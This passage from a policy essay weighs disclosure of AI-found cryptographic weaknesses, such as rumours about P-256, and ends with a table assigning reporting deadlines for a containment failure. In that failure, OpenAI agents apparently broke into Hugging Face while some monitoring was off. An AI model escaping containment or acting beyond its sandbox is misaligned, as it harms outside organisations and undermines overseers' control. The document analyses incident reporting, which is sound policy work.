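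The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker. The US government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, also without naming any algorithms, and experts immediately started guessing which ones were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, looked at which algorithms the government had told people to replace. He inferred that the discovery might concern 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of today's web traffic. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256.

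None of this confirms which algorithms are affected. It is hard to tell defenders what to replace without also telling attackers where to look. An official list would still have given attackers certainty, which matters because a capable AI model might rediscover a method once someone points it at the right problem. But the silence left ordinary system administrators with rumours, while well-connected companies such as Cloudflare had received briefings. Soghoian worried that panic would lead organisations to rush the change, which would cost more and could take important systems offline.

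The companies gave no separate reason for withholding the dates of discovery. Rivals might learn something from an exact date about how fast the companies' models are improving. Outsiders could also use it to check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Giving only the month would have kept most of that information from rivals and still allowed a rough check.

The public did get some independent confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, told reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from the US through classified channels, and he would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. Because the agency sells no AI models, its confirmation is worth much more than a second statement from the companies would have been, and it didn't require anyone to reveal the method.

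In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of 6 December, Delangue said, "We need more transparency, more information for everyone to be able to adapt." Whether information helps people adapt is a good test, but most organisations can adapt without knowing how the attack works. They need to know which systems to replace, with what and by when, and the government's guidance already covers much of that.

The timing was worse than the content. Rumours had been circulating since 25 November, and many people confused the secret discoveries with Anthropic's lattice papers. Caputo and colleagues say the statements of 5 December were an attempt to avoid repeating the previous week's chaotic warnings, which had made cryptocurrency prices fall sharply. Knodel thinks commentators should have waited, and that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate". Her advice suits people who know nothing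 definite better than it suits the companies, which knew that the two sets of results were unrelated and could have said so on 2 December, alongside the government's warning.

Keeping a discovery secret is different from stopping the research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues that discoveries should be disclosed cautiously but not slowed down, since adversaries can make the same ones. The companies cited her in their statement. She is one of the founders of modern cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

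It is unclear who will decide when the secrecy ends. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal software flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks this process is biased towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions, because the agencies may want to exploit a weakness that everyone else needs to repair. A panel that includes such outsiders could review the companies' secrecy once a year and publish its decision without the details.

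### One containment failure, sorted

The table applies these arguments to the Hugging Face break-in. The deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. The first deadline is three days, as in New York's law. The second is 30 days, as for the preliminary report on an air accident, and the third is 90 days, as for software flaws. "Researchers" means outsiders who have a public body's approval and have promised confidentiality. The regulator receives everything the researchers receive.

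The middle column follows the tiered position. Confidential reporting would change every row in the same way, by sending the facts to the regulator and only general summaries to the public. Company discretion would remove every deadline, so the last column gives examples of what OpenAI chose to do. It also shows where publication by default would go further.

| Fact | Audience and deadline | Where the other positions differ |
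|---|---|---|
| That an incident occurred | Hugging Face and the regulator at once; the public by 23 July | Discretion: OpenAI told the public on 21 July |
| When it began and when staff noticed | The public, as an estimate by 23 July and in full by 19 August | Discretion: OpenAI published its full account on 26 August |
| Whom it affected | Each organisation at once; the public by 19 August | Publication by default: the public at once |
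| Which safeguards were off | The public by 19 August | Discretion: OpenAI admitted on 26 August that some monitoring had not been running |
| Test design | The public in outline by 19 August; researchers in full | Publication by default: the full design for everyone |
| Scores | The public by 18 October, with the number of tasks and attempts | Discretion: the company could publish only the scores it liked |
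| Tests that broke down or that staff abandoned | Researchers by 19 August; the public, as a list with reasons, by 18 October | Publication by default: the records as well as the list |
| Prompts | Researchers by 19 August; the public by 18 October, without dangerous passages | Discretion: OpenAI left the prompt out of its August report |
| Transcripts | Researchers by 19 August; the public, in edited form, by 18 October | Publication by default: full traces. Discretion: OpenAI let METR quote 30 passages |
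| Technical weaknesses | The software's maker at once; the public 30 days after a repair | Discretion: OpenAI named the outside software on 28 July |
| What the unreleased model can do | The regulator at once; researchers by 19 August; the public, in summary, by 18 October | Publication by default: detailed results for everyone. Discretion: OpenAI described the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol |
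| Reasons for redactions | The public, with each redacted document | Discretion: the company need not explain |
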